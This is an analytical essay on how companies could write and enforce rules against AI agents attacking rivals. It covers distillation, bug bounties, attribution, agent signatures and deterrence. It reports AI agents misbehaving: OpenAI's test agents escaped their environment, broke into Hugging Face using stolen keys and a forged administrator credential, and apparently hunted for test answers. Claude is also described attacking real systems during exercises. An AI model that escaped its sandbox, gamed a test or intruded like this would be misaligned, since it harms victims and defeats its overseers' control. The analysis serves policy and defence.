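AI agents rank near the bottom for distinguishability, which is how easily attack can be told apart from ordinary use. The same model, with the same tools and on the same rented servers, can test its operator's own website for weaknesses or attack a competitor's. Switching from one to the other may take no more than a new address in its instructions.

Companies also use agents throughout their work, including to write software, deal with customers and carry out research. An inspector who read everything a developer's agents had done in a week would learn about unreleased products, unfixed security flaws and perhaps the design of the next model. A neutral auditor would worry the developer less than a rival would, but would still know many of its secrets.

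A rule that limited what agents a company may build would therefore fall in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to limit military AI to fail for these reasons, and suggest that states might do better to regulate behaviour and watch for its effects. But under such a rule, nobody can respond until the damage has happened. Companies can probably tolerate that delay more easily than states can, since much of the damage between them is financial and a court can order compensation. A rule about behaviour also requires less inspection, because the affected company has its own logs of who connected to its computers and what they did.

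### Sixteen million ordinary questions

Logs are of limited use if they contain nothing unusual. Anthropic's distillation report described 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 accounts, and attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax and 3.4 million to Moonshot. If the exchanges had been divided equally, each account would have had about 670, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks.

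Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it saw repeatedly. In it, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with real data and complete reasoning, as many honest customers might. Anthropic recognized a campaign because variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all directed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts made stranger requests, asking Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an already completed answer and write it out step by step, which is useful material for teaching another model to reason. When Anthropic released a new model in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

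Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A company testing a product may send one question in a thousand versions, and many customers switch to a new model the day it comes out. DeepSeek's accounts also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, but developers often use one model to grade another's answers. The signs are much more convincing together. Anthropic could combine them because all the traffic came to it, whereas a distiller that divided its questions among several providers would leave each with only part of the pattern. Resellers also make the pattern harder to see. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

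Anthropic did not publish the underlying logs or any answer from the three companies, so outsiders have to trust its interpretation of the logs. Sokhansanj's doubt about DeepSeek is reasonable based on volume alone, since routine testing could account for 150,000 exchanges, but testing would not so easily account for the requests to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Sokhansanj and Klaassen each raise a version of a broader objection, that American developers condemn a practice close to their own, and Anthropic could not answer it by publishing logs.

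The false accounts are a simpler case. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so these customers had broken its rules before they asked Claude anything. A good rule would forbid the false accounts because they leave a record with the victim, whereas a distiller later uses the answers on its own computers, where the victim can't see what it does.

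### Research or burglary

Permission is harder to judge when a company has invited strangers to attack it. Many technology companies run bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders who find security flaws and report them under written rules.

In October 2026 Cathedral, an AI security startup whose founders had worked for the US Department of Government Efficiency, disclosed that its agents had got inside Anthropic's business systems under such a programme. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents needed less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. They exploited flaws in business software made by other companies. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

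Cathedral presented the work as research and a warning that weaknesses in ordinary office software could expose even the most advanced companies. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice by keeping its access to data to the absolute minimum, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account of the *Washington Post*'s reporting. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it.

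The *Post* asked Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition, to review Cathedral's report. Stamos thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. He may well be right, but that doesn't settle the dispute, because people can discover something valuable while breaking the rules. Cathedral's motives don't settle it either. People familiar with the work said Cathedral wanted to highlight the security problems of leading AI developers. Cathedral also sells security tools, so it had a commercial interest in a spectacular result.

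Three researchers at Hacktron, a small firm in India according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), had done something similar to OpenAI in July. With help from Anthropic's Claude, they combined two flaws to get into several employees' ChatGPT accounts. They too started with another company's product, the software behind OpenAI's community forum. OpenAI paid them $6,500, according to Сизов's *Дослідники використали Claude з Anthropic для злому OpenAI* (2026).

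An observer who saw only the two teams' commands could not have predicted that one team would be paid and the other accused. Anthropic's complaint concerned the programme's rules and what the researchers disclosed afterwards. An arbitrator could examine both, provided that the rules state which systems are open to testing, what data researchers must leave alone and how soon they must report, and that the researchers keep a full record of their agents' actions. Software bought from another company needs separate treatment, because Anthropic can invite people to test its own systems but cannot give permission to test systems that another company runs.

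### When the filters stopped the victim

After the intrusion in July, Hugging Face tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because these contained real attack commands and malicious code. The filters could not distinguish somebody investigating an attack from somebody carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days.

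The filters had the same flaw as the 2013 Wassenaar definition. Both classified material by what it could do, but attack code can do the same things on a defender's computer as on an attacker's. The agents that had broken into Hugging Face were under no such limits, because OpenAI was testing a model without its standard filters.

OpenAI's remedy was to bring Hugging Face into a "trusted access program" that lets it use OpenAI's models without the restrictive filters, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Permission then depends on who is asking. This is an improvement, but a company under attack cannot wait for a provider to vet it, and the provider may be a competitor or, as in this case, the company whose agents did the damage. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident.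 It also says its experience is not an argument against safety filters, which seems right, since attackers send the same requests as defenders.

Companies could make the same mistake if their rule banned possessing attack tools or stolen passwords, because a victim's investigators will usually have both. The rule should explicitly allow a company to study, keep and share the traces of an attack on itself.

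### Rewriting the rule

The rule "Agents must not harm rivals" would have three problems. "Harm" is too broad, since a company can harm a rival by selling a cheaper product. "Rivals" may leave out companies that any sensible rule would protect, such as Hugging Face, which hosts other companies' models and is not obviously a rival of OpenAI. And the duty has to fall on the operator instead of the agent, because an agent cannot pay a fine.

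Adding the word "intentionally" would make the rule worse. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had targeted real systems during an exercise. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet connection. In one exercise, Claude was playing an employee of an invented company and attacking that company's internal systems. An inquiry into the agent's intentions would probably find that it had not intentionally broken the rule, even though its targets were real organizations.

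A more useful draft would rely on facts that computers record:

> An operator breaks this rule if its agent does any of the following to a system that another company controls, unless that company has given written permission for that act on that system: logs in with a password, key or account that belongs to somebody else or that the operator obtained under a false name; gets past a login page, a block or any other technical barrier; copies private data, alters or deletes data, or interrupts a service; or keeps a way back in. The agent's instructions and the operator's intentions may affect the penalty, but not whether the operator broke the rule. A company may study, keep and share the traces of an attack on its own systems.

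The list separates attack from ordinary use mainly by whether the agent had permission, as the American export rule does. Each item on the list should also leave evidence for an investigator to find. A login record identifies the account, and the company that issued the account can say whose it was. Security logs can show that a site refused an agent and that the agent got in anyway. An intruder who wants to return usually leaves behind a key, an account or a program.

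### Five kinds of conduct under the new wording

The draft rule works best against intrusion. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and exploited unknown flaws, so OpenAI would have broken the rule in July regardless of its intent. The ban on keeping a way back in closes the gap that Volt Typhoon exposed in the infrastructure norm. Much of the argument over Cathedral would become a question of whether the bounty's written terms covered those systems and acts. The wording is weaker when a company has left private files on an open server by mistake. An agent that downloads them has not bypassed any barrier, and its operator can plausibly say that the files looked public. But this problem is narrow, and most of the ambiguity that weakened the cyber norms does not carry over to intrusion, because companies have no accepted right to spy on one another.

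When an agent uses a platform against the platform owner's wishes, it is unclear whose permission should count. The draft requires the platform's, so it favours Amazon over Perplexity and gives large platforms a way to shut out competing products. Some drafters will prefer to let customers give permission for their own accounts. Either version could work if agents had to identify themselves, because logs could then show whether an agent had ignored a refusal. Without that requirement, an agent using an ordinary web browser can look just like a person shopping.

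Whether the draft treats extraction as an attack depends on how the distiller got access. It covers accounts under false names and customers that return under a new name after a ban. It does not cover a company that opens an account as itself, pays its bills and trains a model on the answers, or one that collects answers other people have posted online. The drafters could ban the training as well, but proving a breach would then require looking through a competitor's training data, the sort of inspection that Vaynman and Volpe expect parties to refuse. That obstacle applies almost fully to a ban on distillation, but hardly at all to a ban on false accounts.

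The draft covers sabotage only partly. An agent that breaks into a rival's machine to disable it violates the draft in several ways, but a company that hides instructions on its own website does not, because the rival's agent came to the site. A ban on all text addressed to other companies' agents would go too far, because websites have long used a file to tell search engines which pages to skip, and many pages contain invisible descriptions for software that reads aloud to blind visitors. The drafters could instead forbid hidden text that tells an agent to reveal data, spend money or disobey its operator. The text would be the evidence, though a clever attacker could disguise an order as product information. Overloading a website is also hard to judge from a log, since a popular sale produces the same surge in traffic, but it would be easier if the site published a limit on requests in advance.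 The ambiguity therefore carries over to sabotage, but careful drafting can remove much of it.

The draft does not cover deception. An agent that invents a competing offer to get a better price has not broken into anything, and nothing in the transcript of the negotiation shows that the offer is false. Someone would have to check the operator's records, as courts do in fraud cases, where they can order the parties to produce documents. A rule between companies could forbid false statements of fact about offers, products and the agent's own identity, while still letting an agent conceal the highest price its operator would pay. The cyber norms are little help here because they concern what people do to computer systems, not whether statements are true.

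## Tracing an agent's act to the company behind it

A company can often prove from its own logs that an agent broke in and still not know whose agent it was. To find out, it starts with the machine that sent the attack, which may belong to a cloud provider or to another victim, and then looks for the agent's operator. It then has to work out who was responsible, because a customer may have given the agent its orders, or a thief may have been using the operator's account. Finally, it has to convince a court, a cloud provider or the public, who did not see the attack and may distrust a company that accuses its competitor.

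*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes the work of government investigators in much the same way. It argues that investigators reduce uncertainty by degrees, and rejects the common view that they either can trace an attack or can't. They usually start with how the intruder got in and end with who ordered the attack and why. Confidence tends to fall along the way, since a log may record which flaw an intruder exploited but doesn't record the motive.

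### What governments knew but would not show

Investigators can use more than the address an attack came from. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found Spanish slang in Careto, a spying program whose control servers sat in countries from Malaysia to Austria. The man who ran Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had also used in a post giving his real email address. The resources needed for an attack are another clue, and they are harder to fake than the language in the code or the hours the attackers work. Rid and Buchanan point out that the builders of Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, would have needed centrifuges of the same type to test it on, which left few suspects apart from governments.

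Governments were often more willing to say they had evidence than to show it. In October 2012 Leon Panetta, then the US defence secretary, warned attackers that the United States could locate them, without showing how. In May 2014, however, the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and its indictment gave names, dates and methods. Rid and Buchanan accept that officials have good reasons for secrecy, since publishing intelligence can expose sources. But they think officials underrate the benefits of publishing details, which makes an accusation more credible, improves the attribution and helps other companies defend themselves.

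The attack on Sony Pictures later in 2014 bore them out. The FBI blamed North Korea but said it had to withhold some evidence to protect its sources, and several security specialists publicly doubted the accusation. The *New York Times* then reported that the National Security Agency had been inside North Korean networks for years, which would explain why the FBI was confident but would not release all its evidence.

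Governments that publicly named an attacker often found that little followed. The five Chinese officers have never stood trial. Repussard, in *There Is No Attribution Problem, Only a Diplomatic One*, notes that investigators have reached high-confidence attributions by combining technical evidence with intelligence, and sees the remaining difficulty as diplomatic. Sakellariadis, in *Extending the 'Attribution Problem'*, thinks that a government considering punishment has to establish more than a name, and that the extra time and evidence this takes discourage it from relying on punishment at all.

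The political scientist Jon Lindsay put more weight on cost in *Tipping the Scales* (2015). Tracing a minor attack may cost more than the damage, so minor attacks go unpunished. An attack on something valuable is usually more complicated, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake, and the victim will spend more to identify them. Frequent minor attacks are therefore poor evidence that nobody can deter a serious one. The same pattern should hold for companies. A developer will hire specialists to trace a break-in at its production systems, but probably not fifty false accounts.

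AI agents make some of the old clues less useful. An agent can write in any language and work through the night, and its coding habits come from an AI model that thousands of other customers may be using. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) suggests that AI could lead to attacks that are very difficult to trace, or flood an investigation with disinformation, but it cites no cases. Skill is still a useful clue while only a few companies have the best models, but it will become less useful once anyone can download a model that is nearly as good.

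### Five suspects and one piece of evidence

An invented case shows how much a clue can help an investigator. An AI agent has copied a company's private files, and five rival companies, A to E, are equally suspect. The agent left traces of unusual software. Such traces would appear 70% of the time if A were responsible, and 10% of the time if any one of the others were.

It is tempting to conclude that A is 70% likely to be guilty. But imagine 500 break-ins like this one, with each rival responsible for 100. A's agents would leave the traces in 70 cases. The other four rivals would leave them in ten cases each, or 40 altogether. The traces would therefore appear in 110 cases, and A would be responsible for 70 of them:

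0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.7 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 64%

That is plenty to justify questioning A. It might be enough for a civil lawsuit, where American courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. It is weak justification for cutting A off from its cloud provider, since more than a third of such accusations would be wrong. The estimate also depends on having the right list of suspects. With ten equally likely suspects instead of five, the same traces would make A only 44% likely to be responsible.

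Suppose that A's agents attach a cryptographic signature to everything they send. The signature would appear 99% of the time if A did it, and 0.25% of the time if any one of the others did. In the 500 break-ins, A's signature would appear in 99 of A's cases and one of everyone else's, so A would be 99% likely to be responsible for a break-in where it appeared. Nearly all the improvement comes from how rarely anyone else can produce the signature. If A's agents signed only 70% of the time, that probability would still be almost 99%.

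This fails if B has stolen A's signing key. If B uses the key as consistently as A does, the signature appears equally often in A's break-ins and in B's, and the probability that A is responsible drops to about 50%. A victim who has not heard about the theft still believes it is 99%.

A missing signature can mislead the victim too. A's agents leave theirs off only 1% of the time, so by the same arithmetic, the probability that A was behind an unsigned break-in would seem to be just 0.25%. But the 99% signing rate describes agents whose operator wants people to recognize them. A company planning a break-in would switch the signature off first. If A always did so, the probability after an unsigned attack would be about 20%, the same as before anyone looked at the evidence.

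### Hiding behind a more suspicious rival

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models mathematically how attackers behave when they know that victims reason this way. In the model, several possible attackers face one defender, who receives an imperfect signal about whether an attack occurred and who was responsible, then decides whether to retaliate and against whom. Retaliating against the guilty attacker offsets some of the damage, while retaliating against an innocent party adds to it.

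The defender can blame the wrong attacker, miss an attack or raise a false alarm, and real investigators have done all three. In 1998 the US Defense Department first blamed Iraq for intrusions into its networks. It sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, the apparent source, and eventually traced the intrusions to three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. For more than a year, Iranian engineers put Stuxnet's damage down to faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to break into its voter database. The attempt turned out to be a test that the party's Michigan branch had paid for.

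The central result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, the others look more innocent, because suspicion is relative. Suppose rival A becomes twice as likely to attack as each of the others, and investigators then find evidence pointing to B, with the same 70% and 10% as before. The probability that B attacked is now 0.7 ÷ 1.2, or 58%, instead of 64%. If victims only act when they are at least 60% sure, B can attack without being punished, though neither its behaviour nor the traces it leaves have changed. B therefore attacks more often, which makes C look more innocent in turn.

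Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean addresses, according to American officials. North Korea was a good disguise because it was already notorious for the Sony attack. Baliga and colleagues cite this case and think it is a mistake for the United States to concentrate on deterring only Russia and China, because other attackers can hide behind the usual suspects. American AI developers could make a similar mistake about distillation. If they assume that a Chinese company is behind every large extraction campaign, an American competitor can run one fairly safely.

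An attacker can also imitate another party. In an extension of the model, attackers prefer to mimic parties that are aggressive or whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. Attackers would therefore want to impersonate a company whose agents reliably sign their requests, so that company would have to guard its signing keys carefully.

Better detection can strengthen or weaken deterrence. It strengthens deterrence when a company catches more attacks that are as easy to trace as the ones it already catches, has fewer false alarms, or names no suspect where it would have named the wrong one. But catching more attacks that are harder to trace can weaken it. Suppose a company retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure who attacked it. Its alarm catches ten attacks a year, and its evidence identifies the right culprit in nine. It then buys a more sensitive alarm that catches ten more attacks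 a year, but these are harder to trace, and the evidence identifies the right culprit in only three. If the company cannot tell the easy cases from the hard ones, it is now right in 12 cases out of 20, or 60%, so it stops retaliating altogether.

Demanding more certainty can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the company has ten cases, each with a suspect who is 80% likely to be guilty. If it retaliates in all ten, it punishes about eight guilty parties. If it first spends months on further tests, the probability might rise to 95% in five cases and fall to 65% in the rest. It then retaliates only in the five stronger cases and punishes fewer than five guilty parties, so attackers who understand this have less reason to fear retaliation.

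Baliga and colleagues propose that a defender decide on its response in advance and stick to it. They find that it may do better to promise less retaliation when the evidence is especially ambiguous. Companies could likewise write a contract that matches each response to the strength of the evidence. A 64% suspicion might oblige a member to search its records, while suspending a member would require something closer to 99%.

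The theory assumes that an attacker decides to attack, which is a large gap for anyone writing rules about AI agents. In July 2026, it seems that nobody made that decision.

### Five days in July

While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, its agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They apparently went to Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. The intrusion into Hugging Face's systems lasted from 11 to 13 July.

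Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, after reporting it to law enforcement. It had worked out that an autonomous system was responsible, apparently one built on software for security research, but it did not know who was running the agents or which AI model they used. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. At first its staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. On 20 July they searched files the agents had stored in an account at another company, found passwords or keys belonging to Hugging Face, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials because it knew its attacker had taken them. It also told OpenAI that its own investigation had found the same storage account and the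 network name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its models were responsible.

These dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report, and other accounts differ slightly. CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which carries Reuters reporting, dates the companies' first communication about the hack to around 20 July, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. Reuters's sources may not have counted a customer's enquiry. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but would not identify them.

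Governments took nearly eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya. This attribution was much faster because the company responsible checked its own records, recognized the activity and disclosed it.

### Whether Hugging Face could have named OpenAI alone

After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote that his company had suspected a frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable models, because the agent was so sophisticated. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* quotes the post. The suspicion was correct but did not identify which lab. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta later said their models had also hacked real systems during testing.

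The machine that sent the attack was a weaker lead, because tracing the attack to it would have led Hugging Face to another victim. The agents had taken over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to the public, and they used it as a base. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) said its models had used four outside accounts during the incident, including one to relay traffic and another to store data. Each account belonged to someone uninvolved in the attack.

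But Hugging Face did recover some of the agent's logs from this base while stopping the intrusion. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, reproduces the company's summary of the roughly 17,600 actions it reconstructed from them. In some of these, the agent submitted answers to a test of hacking ability. The only customer content it had opened was five datasets that appeared to relate to tests of this kind. An investigator could reasonably infer that somebody was testing an AI model and that the model was cheating, but not which laboratory, company or university was running the test.

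The strongest lead was the name of OpenAI's server. It is unclear when Hugging Face noticed the name or how much weight the company gave it at first. On the afternoon of 20 July, Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Hugging Face still did not know which model had powered the attack, and quoted Delangue referring to the "initiating humans" behind it. A server's name in an attacker's files is also ambiguous, since the attacker might work for OpenAI, have broken into OpenAI as well, or want people to blame OpenAI.

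Hugging Face could therefore probably have named OpenAI as a suspect without help, and the FBI might have strengthened the case by demanding records from the cloud and storage companies. It is much harder to see how Hugging Face could have shown that OpenAI's own agents were responsible and that nobody had ordered the attack, because only OpenAI had the agents' instructions and the records of the test.

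OpenAI could not easily have solved the case alone either. Its alert on 19 July concerned its own systems, and the credentials found the next day meant much more once Hugging Face confirmed that an attacker had stolen them. The companies continued to depend on each other afterwards. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) points out that the exact dates of the attack came from Hugging Face, while OpenAI named the product whose flaw had let its agents out. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue had to ask OpenAI to release the details of the hack so that others in the industry could study them. OpenAI published its technical report in August, but Hugging Face could not have forced it to without going to court.

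The case is encouraging evidence that attribution can work between companies that want to cooperate, but it is weak evidence about other situations. Hugging Face quickly accepted that OpenAI had meant no harm, and OpenAI had little to gain from denying an incident that Hugging Face and the FBI were already investigating. Schneier thinks the incident would have caused an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Hugging Face might then have had only the name of a server and a good theory about a test, and the company might have flatly denied involvement.

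### Number plates for agents

If agents carried reliable identifiers, their victims would be spared some of the work of tracing them. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, so that anyone who dealt with it could look up relevant information. Ideally the identifier would lead to a company that could answer questions and stop the agent.

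Websites already have a crude way to identify the programs that visit them. A browser or automated program normally sends each site a user agent string, a line of text that gives its name, but anyone can copy another program's string. Some operators also publish the network addresses their agents use. These are harder to fake, but they don't identify an agent reliably when it runs on a customer's computer or shares a cloud provider's addresses with unrelated programs.

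Web Bot Auth replaces the name with a signature. The operator creates a pair of matching keys, which are long numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its website. The agent's software uses the private key to sign each page request, and the signature covers the name of the site and an expiry time. The site fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. A copied signature doesn't work on another site or after it expires, but someone who steals the private key can create new signatures for any site, with new expiry times.

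The scheme builds on a standard for signing web requests, published in 2024 by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. In 2025, a working group there began adapting the standard for automated visitors. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent started signing its requests that year, and Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon's cloud business, which together handle traffic for a large share of the world's websites, introduced ways to check such signatures. Visa used the same method to build a system that helps shops recognize agents that come to buy something. Honest operators have a commercial reason to sign, because a shop is less likely to block an agent it can recognize.

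The 2025 AI Agent Index, an academic survey of 30 prominent agents, found that most did not disclose by default that they were AI. At least six used software settings and network addresses that made them resemble human visitors. Some operators had a commercial motive for this, since many sites block automated visitors. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity shows that an agent that identifies itself may be blocked.

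Governments are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started an initiative on AI agent standards, and its cybersecurity centre asked for comments on how organizations should identify agents and control what they may do. The proposal mainly covered agents that an organization runs in its own systems. It should help an operator work out which of its agents did something, as OpenAI needed to do in July, but a website would still have trouble recognizing a stranger's agent.

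### What a signature leaves out

Identifiers mark only the agents whose operators choose to use them. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign an agent's requests, but this did not help Hugging Face, because the agents in the test were never supposed to reach a public website. A law could require every agent to carry an identifier, but an operator who wanted to hide could remove it. Identifiers would still help indirectly, because if most honest agents signed their requests, a site could refuse or slow down the unsigned ones and examine them more closely. This would work better at a shop's checkout than on a public page that anonymous people are free to read.

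Keys are also only as safe as the computers that hold them. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained a signing key from one of its internal systems and used it to forge an administrator's credentials. The organizations that vouch for identities are vulnerable too. Rid and Buchanan recount how a hacker who said he was Iranian broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites as genuine. He issued false certificates for Google and other sites, which allowed him to intercept the email of as many as 300,000 Iranians. Any scheme for identifying agents needs a quick way to cancel a stolen key and warn everybody who relies on it.

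When an agent uses a model through the developer's own service, the developer can usually see which account sent the instructions and can close it. The developer has no such records for copies of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. On 16 July Hugging Face could not tell whether its attacker was using a commercial service or a downloaded model. If the model was downloaded, its developer would have had no records to search, even if Hugging Face had recognized the model from its style. The operator's cloud provider might still know who rented the computers, unless the operator owned them.

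Even a genuine signature may name the wrong company. One company may train a model, a second may use it to build a shopping assistant, and a third may rent out the browser that the assistant controls. The signature may belong to the third company, which has never seen the user's instructions. Each company has part of the record, and a court may disagree with all of them about who was responsible, as the Amazon case suggests. In July, OpenAI had developed the models, run the agents and set the task, so identifying it answered all these questions. An attack through a chain of suppliers would take much longer to trace.

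### Where companies have it easier

Companies should find it easier than governments to show their evidence, because a victim's case rests largely on its own logs and it has no spies to protect. It may still worry about frightening customers or teaching attackers how it detects them. When Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distillation, it said it had identified them from network addresses, information attached to their requests and, in some cases, help from other companies. Some of the information matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Outsiders could not check this evidence, though it sounds persuasive, just as they could not check the FBI's evidence about Sony. An independent examiner could have inspected the logs in confidence and published a conclusion.

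The larger advantage is that an operator can keep a record of every instruction its agent receives and nearly everything the agent does. Governments rarely had anything comparable for the hackers who worked for them. A court can order a company within its reach to produce those records, and a contract can require it to keep them. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July contained no addresses, account names or other traces that another company could have searched for, and OpenAI's message the next day was about its own data. A rule could have brought the two sets of evidence together sooner:

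> An operator must record the account and instructions behind each outside connection its agents make, and keep those records for at least six months. If a victim sends the operator traces of an attack, the operator must search those records within two days and tell the victim about any match.

OpenAI might then have found the match by 19 July, and a company that refused to search would at least have broken a clear rule. The victim should be able to send the traces to every likely operator without first accusing one of them. It could use a confidential intermediary if it does not want competitors to see how it was attacked.

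Such a duty is much less useful against an operator that lies about what it found, or one in a country whose courts will not help. When attackers use stolen keys or downloaded models, the evidence will still sometimes lead to the wrong company or to none. An American victim that traces an attack to a company in Shanghai and gets a denial is in roughly the same position as the Justice Department in 2014, able to publish the name, dates and methods but unable to make anyone come to court.

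## Checking whether keeping the rule pays

A company may attack even when it knows the victim can trace the attack, because it expects few consequences. Its decision depends on what it would gain and what it would probably lose.

Game theorists study this kind of choice with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. Suppose that companies A and B each earn $20 million a year while neither attacks the other. If only one attacks, it earns $30 million and its victim earns $5 million. If both attack, each earns $10 million. A earns more by attacking whether or not B attacks, since $30 million beats $20 million and $10 million beats $5 million. B can reason the same way, so both attack and each earns $10 million instead of $20 million.

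Companies usually compete for more than a year, though. If B answers an attack by attacking every year afterward, A gains $10 million in the first year and loses $10 million in each later year. If A expects the rivalry to last five more years, it can expect to lose $50 million over those years, provided B finds out who attacked it.

Fines and lost contracts add to this cost. A simple test puts the pieces together:

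> A company keeps the rule if G ≤ p × q × (S + V)

G is what the company gains by breaking the rule, p is the chance that somebody traces the breach to it, and q is the chance that a traced breach leads to punishment. S is the penalty, and V is the value of the future cooperation the company would lose.

In the example, G is $10 million and V is $50 million. If S is also $50 million, a company that suffers the full punishment loses $100 million. But suppose victims trace only one breach in five, and a quarter of traced breaches lead to punishment. The expected cost is then 0.2 × 0.25 × $100 million, or $5 million, which is less than G, so breaking the rule pays.

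If victims could trace 90% of breaches, the expected cost would rise to $22.5 million and the company would keep the rule. But better tracing achieves little if punishment is rare. If q were 0.1 instead of 0.25, the expected cost would fall to $9 million and the company would break the rule again. If victims traced every breach but only one in twenty led to punishment, the expected cost would be $5 million, the same as before tracing improved.

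Slow tracing is also a problem, because the gain can grow until somebody stops the intruder. If access to a rival's files is worth $2 million a week, an intruder gains $10 million in five weeks but $40 million in twenty, which is well above the $22.5 million the intruder should expect to lose.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that governments need ways to detect violations and should not rely on goodwill. They set enforcement aside as a separate subject, which is reasonable in a study of verification. Companies that did the same in a contract would improve detection (p) but leave enforcement (q) to chance.

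### Punishing a company that did nothing

The test assumes that only rule-breakers suffer. Green and Porter (1984) dropped that assumption in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, which studies a cartel, a group of firms that agree to sell less to keep prices high. The firms have to police the agreement themselves, and each sees the market price but not how much the others are selling. A low price may mean that somebody is cheating, or only that customers are buying less.

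In the model, the firms start a price war whenever the price falls below a certain level, then go back to cooperating after a fixed time. This threat is enough to stop anyone from cheating, but price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms have to go through with them even though they can work out that nobody cheated, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored a low price.

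Two AI companies that share warnings about attacks could have the same trouble. Suppose they agree to stop sharing for three months whenever one sees suspicious traffic from the other, and that harmless mistakes cause such traffic in 2% of months. Even if both companies are honest, they have about a 22% chance of stopping at least once in the first year.

False alarms also make cheating more attractive, because a company that may be punished even if it complies has less reason to keep the rule. In the example with good tracing, a company that broke the rule had a 22.5% chance of losing $100 million. If a company that kept the rule had a 15% chance of losing the same amount through a false alarm, breaking the rule would raise the risk by only 7.5 percentage points. That adds $7.5 million to the expected loss, which is less than the $10 million gain from cheating.

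The firms in Green and Porter's model return to cooperating after a while. A contract between AI companies should do the same by making most suspensions end automatically, since a permanent expulsion based on a false alarm would deprive both sides of everything they hoped to gain from working together.

### What China promised in September 2015

The best test of these ideas in cyber diplomacy is the agreement on commercial espionage between the United States and China. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers were stealing their designs and business plans for Chinese competitors. The US government charged the five Chinese officers in May 2014, and three months later it charged a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, over the theft of military aircraft designs. In April 2015 President Obama authorized sanctions on hackers and on those who profited from stolen trade secrets.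 That August, the *Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals.

A week before President Xi Jinping's visit in September, Obama told business leaders that the coming measures would show China that the United States was more than "mildly upset". On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal intellectual property for commercial advantage. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* says officials would meet twice a year to review how each side answered the other's requests for help. The agreement contained no penalty. The Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding' with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary* quotes Obama asking, "are words followed by actions?" He said he was still prepared to impose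 sanctions.

In June 2016, the American security company FireEye published a study of 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or working for Chinese interests. It had identified 262 successful intrusions since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

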